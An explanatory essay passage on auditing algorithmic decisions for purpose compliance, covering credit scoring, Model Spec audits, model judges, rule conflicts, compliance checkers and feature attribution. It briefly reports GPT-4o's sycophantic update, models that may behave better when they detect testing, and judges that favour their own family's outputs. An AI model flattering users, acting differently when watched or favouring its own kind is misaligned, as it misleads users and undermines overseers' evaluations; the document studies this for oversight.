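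Lenders usually have mixed purposes too. The lender that refused the applicant at a score of 0.28 wanted both to estimate risk and to make money, and the refusal fits both purposes. The question of which one it was really for may have no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the lender's reasoning.

### What people mean by "purpose"

A definition of purpose based on planning would be little use if the people who write and read policies meant something else by the word. Tschantz and colleagues used an online survey, with 187 usable responses, to compare it with the main alternative, that an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose. They had found this alternative implicit in earlier enforcement software.

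Participants read about a hospital whose policy allowed it to share patients' records with outside specialists only for treatment. In each of four versions of the story, a case worker shared a record. The case worker's goal was either to treat the patient or to cut the hospital's costs, and the treatment either worked or failed. Each participant read all four versions in random order and judged whether the case worker had obeyed the policy.

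When the goal was treatment and the treatment failed, 95% of respondents thought the case worker had obeyed. When the goal was to cut costs and the treatment succeeded, 71% thought the case worker had not obeyed, while 24% thought they had. Both majorities contradict the alternative definition, though a fair number of people excuse a bad motive when things turn out well. The survey supports the definition of purpose, but its stories stated the case worker's goal outright, so it doesn't show that an auditor can tell from behaviour whether the definition applies.

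### From planners to scoring models

A credit model computes a score from an application and takes no further steps. It doesn't plan, so on this account the score serves no purpose of the model's own. The purposes belong to the lender, which chose what to predict, which data to use and where to set the threshold. Much of the theory still applies if the overseer asks whether a system built only for the declared purpose could have produced these outputs, rather than what the model was trying to do.

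A reviewer can sometimes conclude that a whole decision rule, like the needless referral, doesn't fit the purpose its developer declared. One example is the American health algorithm that predicted costs. Models trained on the same hospital's data to predict illness chose a noticeably different group of patients, which is strong evidence that a system built only to find the sickest patients would have ranked them differently.

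She can rarely answer no about a single applicant. To show that a score of 0.28 was not the best available estimate, she would have to know what the best estimate was, and a sound model could easily have given this applicant 0.28. An approval or refusal that looks sensible, like the referral after an inconclusive X-ray, fits the declared purpose but may also fit several others.

The overseer can use the idea of redundancy to test inputs. To find out whether applicants' app habits help the model predict late payment, she can shuffle that input so that each applicant gets somebody else's habits, leave everything else unchanged, and measure whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the model either doesn't use the input or uses it without benefit to the declared purpose. If they do, the input helps, but it may also serve an excluded purpose. For example, an applicant's neighbourhood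 can predict late payment and also stand in for ethnic origin.

Retraining the model without an input tests whether the input is necessary, which is different from whether the current model relies on it. If two inputs carry the same information, each can be unnecessary on its own even though the model needs one of them. A lender could therefore truthfully report that dropping app habits and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the model it uses depends heavily on them.

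The applicant wanted to know whether the lender had used her app habits against her, which is a question about the use of information. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extend their account from actions to information use with partially observable MDPs, in which the agent doesn't know for certain what state it is in and must act on the information it has. Their account still assumes an agent that plans, so for a credit model the overseer would apply it to the lender.

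An overseer with access to a model has one big advantage over a hospital auditor. She can submit the same application again with one fact changed, whereas nobody can send a doctor back to the same patient with a clearer X-ray. This lets her test cases that aren't in the log. She still can't try everything, especially if the model reads thousands of transactions per customer, so she has to choose a sample of tests and draw conclusions about the rest.

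### Turning a provider's rules into tests

Sampling is also the main method for language models, because nobody could write an MDP that covers everything people ask a chatbot. Researchers write prompts that test each of a provider's published rules and count how often the model's answers comply. Because these rules cover general conduct, a good score is only weak evidence that a model suits a particular use.

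Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, carried out the first systematic audit of this kind. They used three documents: 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, and 23 rules that Google DeepMind had published for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The audit had three roles, all played by language models:

1. A test-maker read a statement, thought of situations in which it would matter, and wrote prompts for them. For a rule that the model should be "rationally optimistic", one situation was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement.
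2. A candidate, which was the model under audit, answered the prompts.
3. A judge read the statement, the prompt and the answer, and decided whether the answer complied.

To choose the prompts, Ahmed and colleagues ran the process repeatedly with GPT-4.1 in all three roles and had the judge give scores from 1 to 5. They then picked 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores, so that the tests would draw out both good and bad answers. They checked a small random subset of the resulting 2,360 prompts by hand. They gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers.

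The main measure, called three-way consistency, was whether a provider's model follows the provider's own rules, as judged by the provider's own model. This is a modest standard, since the provider controls all three parts. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and they don't rank the companies fairly, because each was measured against different rules. Google's result is the hardest to interpret, since its rules were written for an older system than the one tested.

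In March 2026, OpenAI published an audit of its own models, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation, along with a note on what would count as compliance in that case. GPT-5 Thinking judged the answers, giving each one five scores from 1 to 7. An answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

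| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously, because they don't reflect how much each rule matters or how often each situation comes up. The prompts were simple, everyday, text-only requests, with no attempts to trick the model. The older models were also at a disadvantage because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training them, so some of the newer models' improvement comes from changes to the rules.

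### How little a passed test proves

The asymmetry from the X-ray example applies here too. If a rule has no exceptions, one bad answer proves that the model sometimes breaks it, but good answers only limit how often it is likely to do so. A model that broke a rule in one answer out of ten would still pass all 20 of SpecEval's tests for that rule about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). OpenAI's audit averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and a model that broke a clause half the time would pass three tests in a row 12.5% of the time. Both audits are therefore better at comparing models overall than at showing that any of them follows a particular rule.

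Such calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble what the model will encounter in use. SpecEval's prompts don't resemble typical use, because the researchers selected them to produce a mixture of good and bad answers. Some advanced models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave better in the audit than in use. Because tests of behaviour can miss a hidden objective, researchers in a separate line of work look for one inside the model.

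*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes behavioural evidence, from watching what models do, from process evidence, from knowing how developers build and check them. It finds significant gaps in both. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree with users, which went against the company's own Model Spec. The failure came to light after release. Ahmed and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals in training. Only the company could explain how its training had caused the flattery that outsiders observed.

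### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Every score in these audits depends on the judge. Suppose a model complies in 90% of its answers, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Now suppose a second judge passes all the good answers but has the same blind spots as the model, and so passes 80% of the bad ones too. The same answers now score 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

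When a provider's model judges its own answers, it may well misread a rule the same way it did when answering. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5 Thinking was the judge and also scored highest, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. It may follow the rules best, or it may have missed some of its own mistakes, and we can't tell which from the totals alone. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by giving the judge human-checked notes on what compliance meant in each case, and by testing those notes on sample answers that people had labelled.

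*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which language models assessed job applications from 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations. The models systematically preferred applications written by a model from their own family, whatever their quality, with a bias of between 67% and 82%.

One remedy is to use several judges from different companies. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their audit with the average verdict of three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the scores barely changed. This suggests that favouritism didn't drive their main results, but all three judges could still have made the same mistakes.

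Ahmed and colleagues found a likely mistake of this kind. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm told the model to try to prevent the harm, but also to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, the models explained how to perform CPR, the emergency procedure for someone whose heart has stopped. The judges marked these answers as violations because the instructions were too specific, which is partly why almost every model scored low on the rule. The researchers think that the answers served the rule's purpose of preventing harm and that the judges read its wording too narrowly. Another reading is that the judges applied the rule correctly and OpenAI had written it badly.

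Small judges do considerably worse. Dussert tested four models, with between 1.7 and 7 billion weights, on 49 prompts and answers already annotated for compliance with European rules on matters such as data protection and accessibility. The best model agreed with the annotations 69.1% of the time and the worst 51.5%. Changing only the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points, so the verdicts depended partly on that order. These results don't show how well much larger judges perform, but some organisations will use small ones because they can run them without sending confidential data to another company.

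Dussert proposes asking a person when judges disagree, instead of averaging their judgments. This is sensible for borderline cases and would help an overseer decide where to spend her time. It would not have caught the CPR answers if the judges all agreed on them.

### Rules that no answer can satisfy

Some failures aren't the model's fault, because the rules conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such conflicts in the text of OpenAI's Model Spec. Under one rule, the model shouldn't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code should normally run without errors. Suppose a user submits code with a syntax error, asks the model to add explanatory comments, and wants only code in reply. The model must either return code that won't run or make a change the user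 didn't ask for.

Xie and colleagues count two rules as inconsistent if they have the same authority and, in some realistic situation, both apply and no response satisfies both. The Model Spec ranks its rules, so a higher rule settles any conflict with a lower one. Xie and colleagues also consider examples and exceptions elsewhere in the document, which often resolve apparent conflicts.

Their method split the document into 405 rules. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so they sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and authority. A language model then searched each group for conflicts and had to describe a specific situation for each one it reported. It reported 13, and people confirmed five. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the findings and began discussing them internally. Eight of the 13 reports failed the human check, which is one more reason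 not to rely on a model's verdict alone.

The search found five conflicts among 405 rules, but it covered only conflicts between rules of equal rank within a group, so there could be more. Conflicts also affect how an overseer should read a violation, because if a prompt triggers two conflicting rules, a judge that considers only one will pass or fail the answer depending on which rule it was given. The travelling lecturer had a similar problem, because he couldn't follow the best plan for New York and the best plan for Washington at once.

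An overseer could instead look for conflicts by testing models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) presents models with situations where they must trade one value against another, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the rules may be unclear. Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because of how companies trained them. Models may also resolve a genuine conflict the same way, leaving no disagreement to notice. Other audits could usefully adopt the stress test's "ambiguous" verdict, which its judge can return when the Model Spec doesn't settle whether a response is acceptable. With only two verdicts available, an overseer will either mistake a defect in the rules for a fault in the model or miss the defect.

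### Compliance checkers that take the provider's word

Many organisations use online compliance checkers to find out whether an AI system complies with the law, without ever testing its behaviour. Most of these checkers are questionnaires about the system that produce a report. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 of them, including one from the European Commission. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

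Eight of the 12 checkers are questionnaires, and two are chatbots that rely on the user's description of the system. Of the remaining two, one relates a model's results on standard tests to the principles of the AI Act, and one assesses documentation. Most checkers therefore rely on what the user says, and Tao and colleagues found that the tools often fail to validate it.

This is a serious weakness when the question is about purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants but describes it in a questionnaire as a tool for organising documents. The checker would probably place it in a low-risk category and tell the company so in its report. An overseer who sent the software a few dozen CVs would discover that it ranked people.

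Even when users answer honestly, the reports have limited value. Tao and colleagues completed the eight questionnaires for six systems, including a CV-screening tool, a customer-service chatbot and a spam filter, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Many gave a risk category without establishing the facts that would support it, such as whether the respondent was the system's provider or only its user. The reports' recommendations often repeated the law instead of naming specific steps. The checkers covered risk categories better than the duties that would require someone to examine the system, such as those on data quality and robustness. Tao and colleagues conclude that the checkers can help people navigate the law at an early stage, but may give them a "false sense of compliance".

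## Why explaining a decision does not justify it

The applicant could have a perfect account of how the lender's model arrived at 0.28 and still not know whether the lender was right to refuse her. Yet most research on explaining machine decisions treats explanations as a way to assess whether a decision is justified, according to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, build a framework on the difference between how a decision came about and why it is acceptable. The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer add that a justification has to refer to a norm, which could be moral, political or legal. An explanation is wrong if it misdescribes the process, whereas a justification is wrong if its facts are false, its norm is bad, or the decision doesn't follow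 from the facts and the norm.

### Having one without the other

Suppose the lender uses a regression that includes the applicant's postcode. Without the postcode, her sum z is −1.45, which gives a 19% chance of default, under the lender's threshold of 20%. Her postcode adds 0.5, raising z to −0.95 and her chance of default to 28%. The lender tells her all of this, and she can check the arithmetic. The explanation is complete and faithful, but it gives her no reason to accept that a lender may count people's postcodes against them. Her postcode might predict default because a large local employer is closing, or because it stands in for ethnic origin, and the formula would be the same in both cases.

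Now suppose a deep network gives another applicant a 60% chance of default, and nobody can explain how it calculated that score. He lost his job last month, and his debt payments exceed his income. The lender has a published policy of refusing anyone in that position. A loan officer can justify the refusal, but not the score, by citing the policy and the applicant's bank statements. She doesn't need to know how the network reached the score, or whether it took his job loss or debt payments into account.

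Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, connect this to the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because he thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease and knows the transfusion service will test for it and tell him. We know why he did it, but it was a bad reason, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk. Babic and colleagues think current explanation software is meant to give something like a motivating reason for a model's output but usually fails to. They would prefer organisations to give normative reasons, which don't depend on access to the model's internals.

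### What a list of features leaves out

The general argument that explanations of single decisions can't justify them draws on Henin and Le Métayer, Loi and colleagues, and Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. It can be set out in steps:

1. At best, an explanation of a single decision faithfully reports which facts about a person the model used and how much each one affected the output.
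2. To justify the decision, someone has to show that it is acceptable by some norm, such as the law or the declared purpose.
3. If the decision rests on those facts, this means showing that it is acceptable to judge people in general by them.
4. That depends on what the organisation is trying to achieve, how well each fact predicts it, what else the fact stands in for, and who bears the errors.
5. An explanation of a single decision contains none of this information.
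6. So an explanation of a single decision doesn't justify it.

Loi and colleagues mainly support the later steps. A lender that tells the applicant she would have got the loan without the late payment takes for granted that late payments should count. She learns what to change, but not why lenders should judge anybody that way. A model's accuracy and the spread of its errors between groups can be seen only across many decisions, as they were with the American health algorithm. A model that disadvantages an ethnic group through postcodes may never produce an explanation that mentions ethnicity. Conversely, an explanation might show that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, which looks like discrimination, even though the designers included race to even out the model's error rates between groups.

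Selbst and Barocas try to explain why explanations still seem to justify decisions. They distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complex for people to understand, from nonintuitive ones, which people can understand but rely on statistical relationships that make no intuitive sense. An explanation can help people understand an inscrutable model. But someone who concludes from an explanation that the decision was fair has relied on intuition as the "unacknowledged bridge between a descriptive account and a normative evaluation".

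For example, if the lender cites a late payment, most people will supply the missing step, because they already believe that people who paid late once are more likely to do so again. If it cites her habit of opening the app at three in the morning, they have no such belief to draw on. The habit might predict default just as well, and it might reflect money worries or night shifts. Selbst and Barocas point out that organisations value machine learning partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, so intuition helps least where the technology is most useful.

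The argument shows that an explanation isn't enough to justify a decision, but an explanation can still help an overseer judge one. Step 5 is true of an explanation taken alone, but an overseer also knows the law and the declared purpose. If a faithful explanation shows that a lender refused a woman because she was pregnant, the overseer needs little else to conclude that the refusal was unacceptable. It is therefore easier to use an explanation to refute a justification than to establish one, though the example of race and error rates shows that refuting one can also take further inquiry.

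Selbst and Barocas suggest that developers document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. They think evidence of care and thought can sometimes justify relying on a pattern when nobody can tell intuitively whether it is a reasonable basis for decisions. This seems right as a way to judge the developers' conduct, but such evidence, like Kroll's appeal to a system's design, can't show whether the model misjudged a particular person.

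### Justifiable credit scoring

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that lenders should give refused customers a justification rather than a technical explanation. Explanation software might, for example, attribute 40% of a refusal to the applicant's age of 55. Górski thinks this kind of output mainly suits developers, who use it to debug and improve their models. In studies he cites, some of them his own, lawyers were shown texts with the passages that most influenced a model marked by software, and didn't know how to interpret the markings. Figures for a whole model can also mislead a customer about her own case. Income might have half the weight overall while her credit history decided the outcome. A lender that passes on these numbers formally meets its duty to explain but leaves the customer no better able to respond, which Górski calls a "regulatory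 fiction".

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. People expect a judge to justify her decision by arguing from the facts and the law, not by reporting which neurons fired while she was deciding. She may consult an expert witness, but she can't justify her judgment merely by saying that the expert reached the same conclusion. He thinks the same applies to a bank that relies on a credit score. The bank's justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and show how the decision follows from them.

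This is a better standard for a refusal letter than a list of percentages, because each part gives the customer something to dispute. She can say that a fact is false, that a term doesn't apply, or that the conclusion doesn't follow. But the comparison with a judge is weak because a judge who can't find good reasons for the decision she had in mind is supposed to change it, while a credit model produces its score before anyone looks for reasons. A skilled writer could probably defend a refusal at almost any score. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models sometimes present false information as fact. The rules might catch false statements, but they wouldn't stop the software from justifying a refusal with respectable reasons that played no part in the score.

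One remedy is to control when the lender gives its reasons. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) describes how American courts review a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. A lender could follow the same principle by requiring an employee to write down the justification before refusing a loan, and to approve the loan if she can't find one. The justification would then affect whether the loan is refused.

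Even so, a written justification can be incomplete or untrue. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons from online platforms that had restricted users' content or accounts. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, which is the explanation a justification most needs. The sample was small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the coding. Brandes also tested automatic checks on made-up decision records and found that a false record could pass every one. An overseer can tell from the record whether a lender has given relevant reasons, but needs other evidence to tell whether they are true.

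### When a justification depends on an explanation

Many writers think that separating justification from explanation goes too far, because people often need an explanation to find out whether a decision was justified. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People subject to powerful institutions need to understand the rules that affect them, both to plan ahead and to object when an institution has treated them badly. She wants explanations to include the reasons for the rules as well as what caused the outcome. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly hold that contesting a decision requires knowing its rationale as well as how the system works.

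Babic and colleagues give an example that supports this view better than their own. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The hospital's justification holds if this is because the White patients are sicker, but it may fail if the hospital's measure misses illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues accept that the cause matters, but to find it, the hospital has to investigate how its decisions came about.

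They also compare the overseer to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to discover what really moved her. In a footnote, they concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception matters because overseers of credit models often have a similar worry, that a score depended on something it shouldn't have. Refusing the unemployed applicant was acceptable under the lender's policy, however the network got to 60%. But if the policy also promised that ethnic origin would play no part in the score, the loan officer couldn't establish from the applicant's bank statements that it had played none.

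How much explanation an overseer needs depends on the norm. If the norm concerns only the result, such as giving a kidney to the patient who will benefit most, she can compare the result with the patients' records. If the norm forbids deciding on certain grounds, she also needs evidence about how the system reached its output. That evidence can come from an explanation or from tests that change one fact at a time. Purpose compliance includes not serving an excluded purpose, so she will usually need some evidence of this kind.

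People may also be owed reasons about their own case without being owed an account of the computer's calculation. Babic and colleagues imagine a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They would justify his place by comparing him with the other patients on how badly he needs a transplant, how likely it is to succeed, and how well he would cope with surgery. Learning that the queue is fair in general wouldn't tell Tom whether the hospital had assessed him correctly on these points.

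### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks that citizens should demand a justification of the system a government uses rather than of each output. She lists five things that officials could justify: the decision about one person, the decision rule, the measure the system optimises, how and how well its developers trained it for that measure, and its effects on different groups. Most explanation methods cover the first two. A system-level justification covers the other three, and officials have to give it themselves, in terms the public can understand, because it involves political choices that cannot be justified by software.

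Pamuk's clearest example is the algorithm that predicted British students' A-level grades after the government cancelled exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. It didn't use machine learning, but it raises the same problem. It relied on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A student given an explanation of her grade might have learned that she needed a higher ranking. The public learned more from the government's account of its aims. The government had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to earlier years, and people could see how these choices had hurt state schools. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education resigned. In Pamuk's view,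 the algorithm was legal, but people judged it unfair by political standards.

By contrast, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published much of the data and methodology behind a tool that scores the risk that a child will be mistreated. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk objects that county officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected, so the openness mainly helped experts.

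The British case shows that a system-level justification can be useful even when it fails, because it gives people something definite to reject. But it doesn't show whether a particular decision was right. A student who believed she deserved an A couldn't tell from the government's aims whether her grade was wrong.

### Whether a good system justifies its mistakes

Loi and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that a good system justifies all its decisions. A lender has to show that its goal is worth pursuing, that its model respects the right constraints, such as fairness, and that the model achieves the goal to a justifiable degree. It also has to apply the model consistently. If it does all of this, every resulting decision is justified, including refusals of people who would have repaid. No model could avoid such errors entirely, because repayment depends partly on what people freely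 choose to do. Reducing them further might also cost too much or require data that the lender shouldn't collect.

The argument adapts an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. He thought we can't tell from someone's share of wealth alone whether it is just, and that we should ask whether it came about through just institutions that treat everybody impartially. He also thought we should judge those institutions by their general tendencies. Loi and colleagues treat an algorithm as a small institution whose design goals serve the same role as Rawls's principles of justice.

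They anticipate that the applicant will accept the system but ask the lender to make an exception for her. An exception for her alone would be unfair to other applicants, and if the lender made one for everyone who asked, the model would no longer serve the goal that justified using it. They add that it seems technically possible for a lender to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, even if nobody can read the rule.

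Rawls's distinction between fair lotteries and criminal trials poses a problem for this argument. In a fair lottery, no winner is more correct than another, so whatever result the procedure gives is just. But a defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, which Rawls called a miscarriage of justice. If lending is more like a trial than a lottery, a good procedure doesn't make a mistaken loan refusal right.

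Loi and colleagues have a partial answer. When the lender decides, there is not yet any fact about whether the applicant will repay, whereas the defendant is already guilty or innocent. This is a good defence of predictions that turn out wrong, but it doesn't cover mistakes about the past or present. If the lender's records wrongly list the applicant's bill as paid late, the lender may apply its rule consistently and still refuse her because of a late payment that never happened. Correcting the error wouldn't be special treatment, since the lender could do the same for everyone in her position and its model would work better.

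The procedural argument therefore gives the lender a reasonable defence for refusing some good borrowers. But the lender can't use it to show that a particular refusal was one of these unavoidable errors rather than the result of bad data or an excluded ground.

### Reliable results without reasons

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whom Müller quotes, define a process as opaque to people who can't access and survey every step of its justification. That seems to rule out justified belief in a black-box model's outputs. Durán answers with computational reliabilism, which he and Karin Jongsma apply to medicine. On this view, we can be justified in believing a result because it came from a reliable process, even if we can't follow the steps. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known results, checks that outputs stay stable when conditions change slightly, a history of successful use,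 and the judgment of experts in the field.

The main difficulty is that a model's reliability depends on the group of people it is measured on. Suppose a credit model is right about 90% of applicants. It might be right about 92% of those with long credit histories, who make up 95% of the total, and only 52% of the rest (0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90). The refused applicant has only two years of history. The model looks trustworthy if the lender counts her among all applicants, but it is little better than a coin toss for people with short histories. A narrower group would resemble her more closely but contain fewer people to test the model on. Her refusal also depends on which model the lender happened to choose, since equally accurate models can disagree about the same person.

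Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may be justified in believing a reliable model's result and still need to consider whether acting on it would be good for the patient. The American health algorithm, for example, predicted costs well but was a poor basis for choosing patients.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should put accuracy ahead of explainability. Doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing how they worked, and plausible theories about the body have often turned out to be wrong. When knowledge of causes is so incomplete, he thinks verifying that a method works matters more than explaining why. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They attribute this trust to clinical trials and the institutions that run and check them.

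This is a strong case for using well-tested black-box models in medicine, but it applies poorly to lending. Painkiller trials measure whether patients' pain gets better, which is what the patients want. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but usually not whether the people it refused would have, unless it lends to some of them as an experiment. Its track record is therefore weakest for refusals, the decisions people most want it to justify. A patient and her doctor also usually want the same result, whereas a lender can profit from a policy that turns away many people who would have repaid. And the patient can decline the treatment, while a refused applicant can't opt out of the refusal.

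### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of black-box models reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. Müller notes that John Zerilli and colleagues have accused critics of holding machines to a higher standard than people. Babic and colleagues cite research suggesting that a judge's written opinion may not reveal what caused her decision, and that she may not know herself. A loan officer who refuses an applicant may mention her late payment when he was really influenced by her accent. If society accepts his decisions, it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate model because nobody can see inside it.

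Müller answers that people ask for enough justification to suit what is at stake, and that nobody asks for full transparency from either people or machines. A court requires a great deal of justification, and everyday life much less. People also want those who rely on an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they made with its help, but they don't expect the system to account for its own reasoning.

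An applicant can also argue with a loan officer. She can tell him that she paid the bill late because she was in hospital, and he can change his mind. If he replies that he always refuses people for one late bill, his manager can check whether he has treated other customers the same way, and discipline him if he hasn't. Pamuk worries that automation removes this kind of personal contact, in which people can speak up for themselves.

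This reply doesn't show that people are less opaque than machines. The officer may sincerely give a false account of his reasons, and nobody can rerun his decision with the applicant's accent changed, whereas an overseer can rerun a model with a different postcode. But the officer has to answer for the decision and can reverse it. A lender that uses a model can offer the same by giving a named employee the power to hear objections and overrule the score. If that employee only reads the score aloud, the applicant loses the advantage of dealing with a person.

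There is also good reason to expect more of a widely used model than of any one officer. A prejudiced officer harms the applicants he sees, who can try another branch or bank, but a model with the same prejudice affects everyone who applies to the lender. If several lenders buy the same model, applicants may have nowhere else to go.

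## What feature attributions can and cannot show about one output

A lender that must give reasons for refusing an applicant can generate them with feature attribution software, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The software might report that the applicant's debts added 0.10 to her score and her late payment added 0.08. It usually calculates these numbers afterward, by running the model on altered versions of her application. Their meaning therefore depends on which alterations it makes, even though they look like the weights in a regression.

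### How LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016, imitates the model around one applicant. It makes many copies of her application with slightly different values, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, usually counting the closest copies most. If x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the model's score for it, and β is a list of weights, one per feature, LIME picks the weights that minimise

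E[(β · x′ − f(x′))²] + λ‖β‖²

Here E is the average over the copies, and the last term keeps the weights small. The weights are the attributions, and they measure roughly how steeply the score changes near the applicant. For the regression that gave her 0.28, LIME would estimate that each extra percentage point of income going to debts adds about 0.006 to her score.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), from 2017, uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, such as the average score of past customers. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline customers' values. With d features, the attribution of feature j is

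φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features. The right-hand bracket is the change in score when feature j switches from the baseline value to the applicant's. The fractions average this change over every order in which the features could switch.

Suppose the lender's baseline is a single customer who, like the applicant, has two years of history, but who spends only 20% of her income on debts and has never paid late. Switching the two features that differ gives four cases, with invented scores from the deep network:

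| Share of income going to debts | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.12 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.28 |

When we switch from the baseline customer's values to the applicant's, her debts add 0.04 to the score if we switch them first and 0.16 if we switch them after the late payment, so their attribution is the average, 0.10. The late payment adds 0.02 if we switch it first and 0.14 if we switch it second, which averages 0.08. The two attributions add up to 0.18, the difference between her score and the baseline customer's.

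These attributions are easy to misread. Removing the late payment from her application would lower her score by 0.14, even though its attribution is 0.08, and would get her the loan under the lender's threshold of 0.20. Her short history gets an attribution of zero because the baseline customer's is equally short, even if the network penalizes short histories heavily. Real models also have far more features. Twenty features already produce more than a million sets to consider, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

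Integrated Gradients, also from 2017, moves from the baseline to the applicant in a straight line, changing every feature a little at each step. At each point it measures how steeply the score rises with each feature. It then averages the slopes and multiplies them by the total change in the feature:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In this formula, x is the applicant, x′ is now the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. The method needs a model with well-defined slopes, such as a neural network.

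### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a customer has used 70% of her available credit, and a lender scores her on that percentage alone. The baseline consists of two other customers, who have used 20% and 80%. Model A's score is the share of credit used. Model B's score is that share plus 0.2 for customers who have used up to 60% of their credit, and beyond that point the score falls at the same rate it rose.

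| Share of credit used | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 70% (the customer) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 80% (baseline) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both models give the customer a score of 0.7 and the baseline customers an average of 0.5, so SHAP attributes 0.2 to her credit use in both cases. If she responds by cutting her credit use to 60%, her score improves to 0.6 under Model A but worsens to 0.8 under Model B.

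Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between this person's score and the average baseline score.
- **Linearity:** if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

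SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes someone whose value for the feature is not close to the applicant's, and that the class of possible models is rich. A rich class contains models that behave in any given way near the applicant and elsewhere follow straight lines with a bend or two. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this requirement.

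Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls with a feature for inputs close to the applicant's. By the theorem, her chance of being right about the rising model she is most likely to get wrong, plus her chance of being right about the falling model she is most likely to get wrong, is at most 1, whatever rule she uses to read the attributions. She could get a total of 1 by tossing a coin, which has a 0.5 chance of being right about each model.

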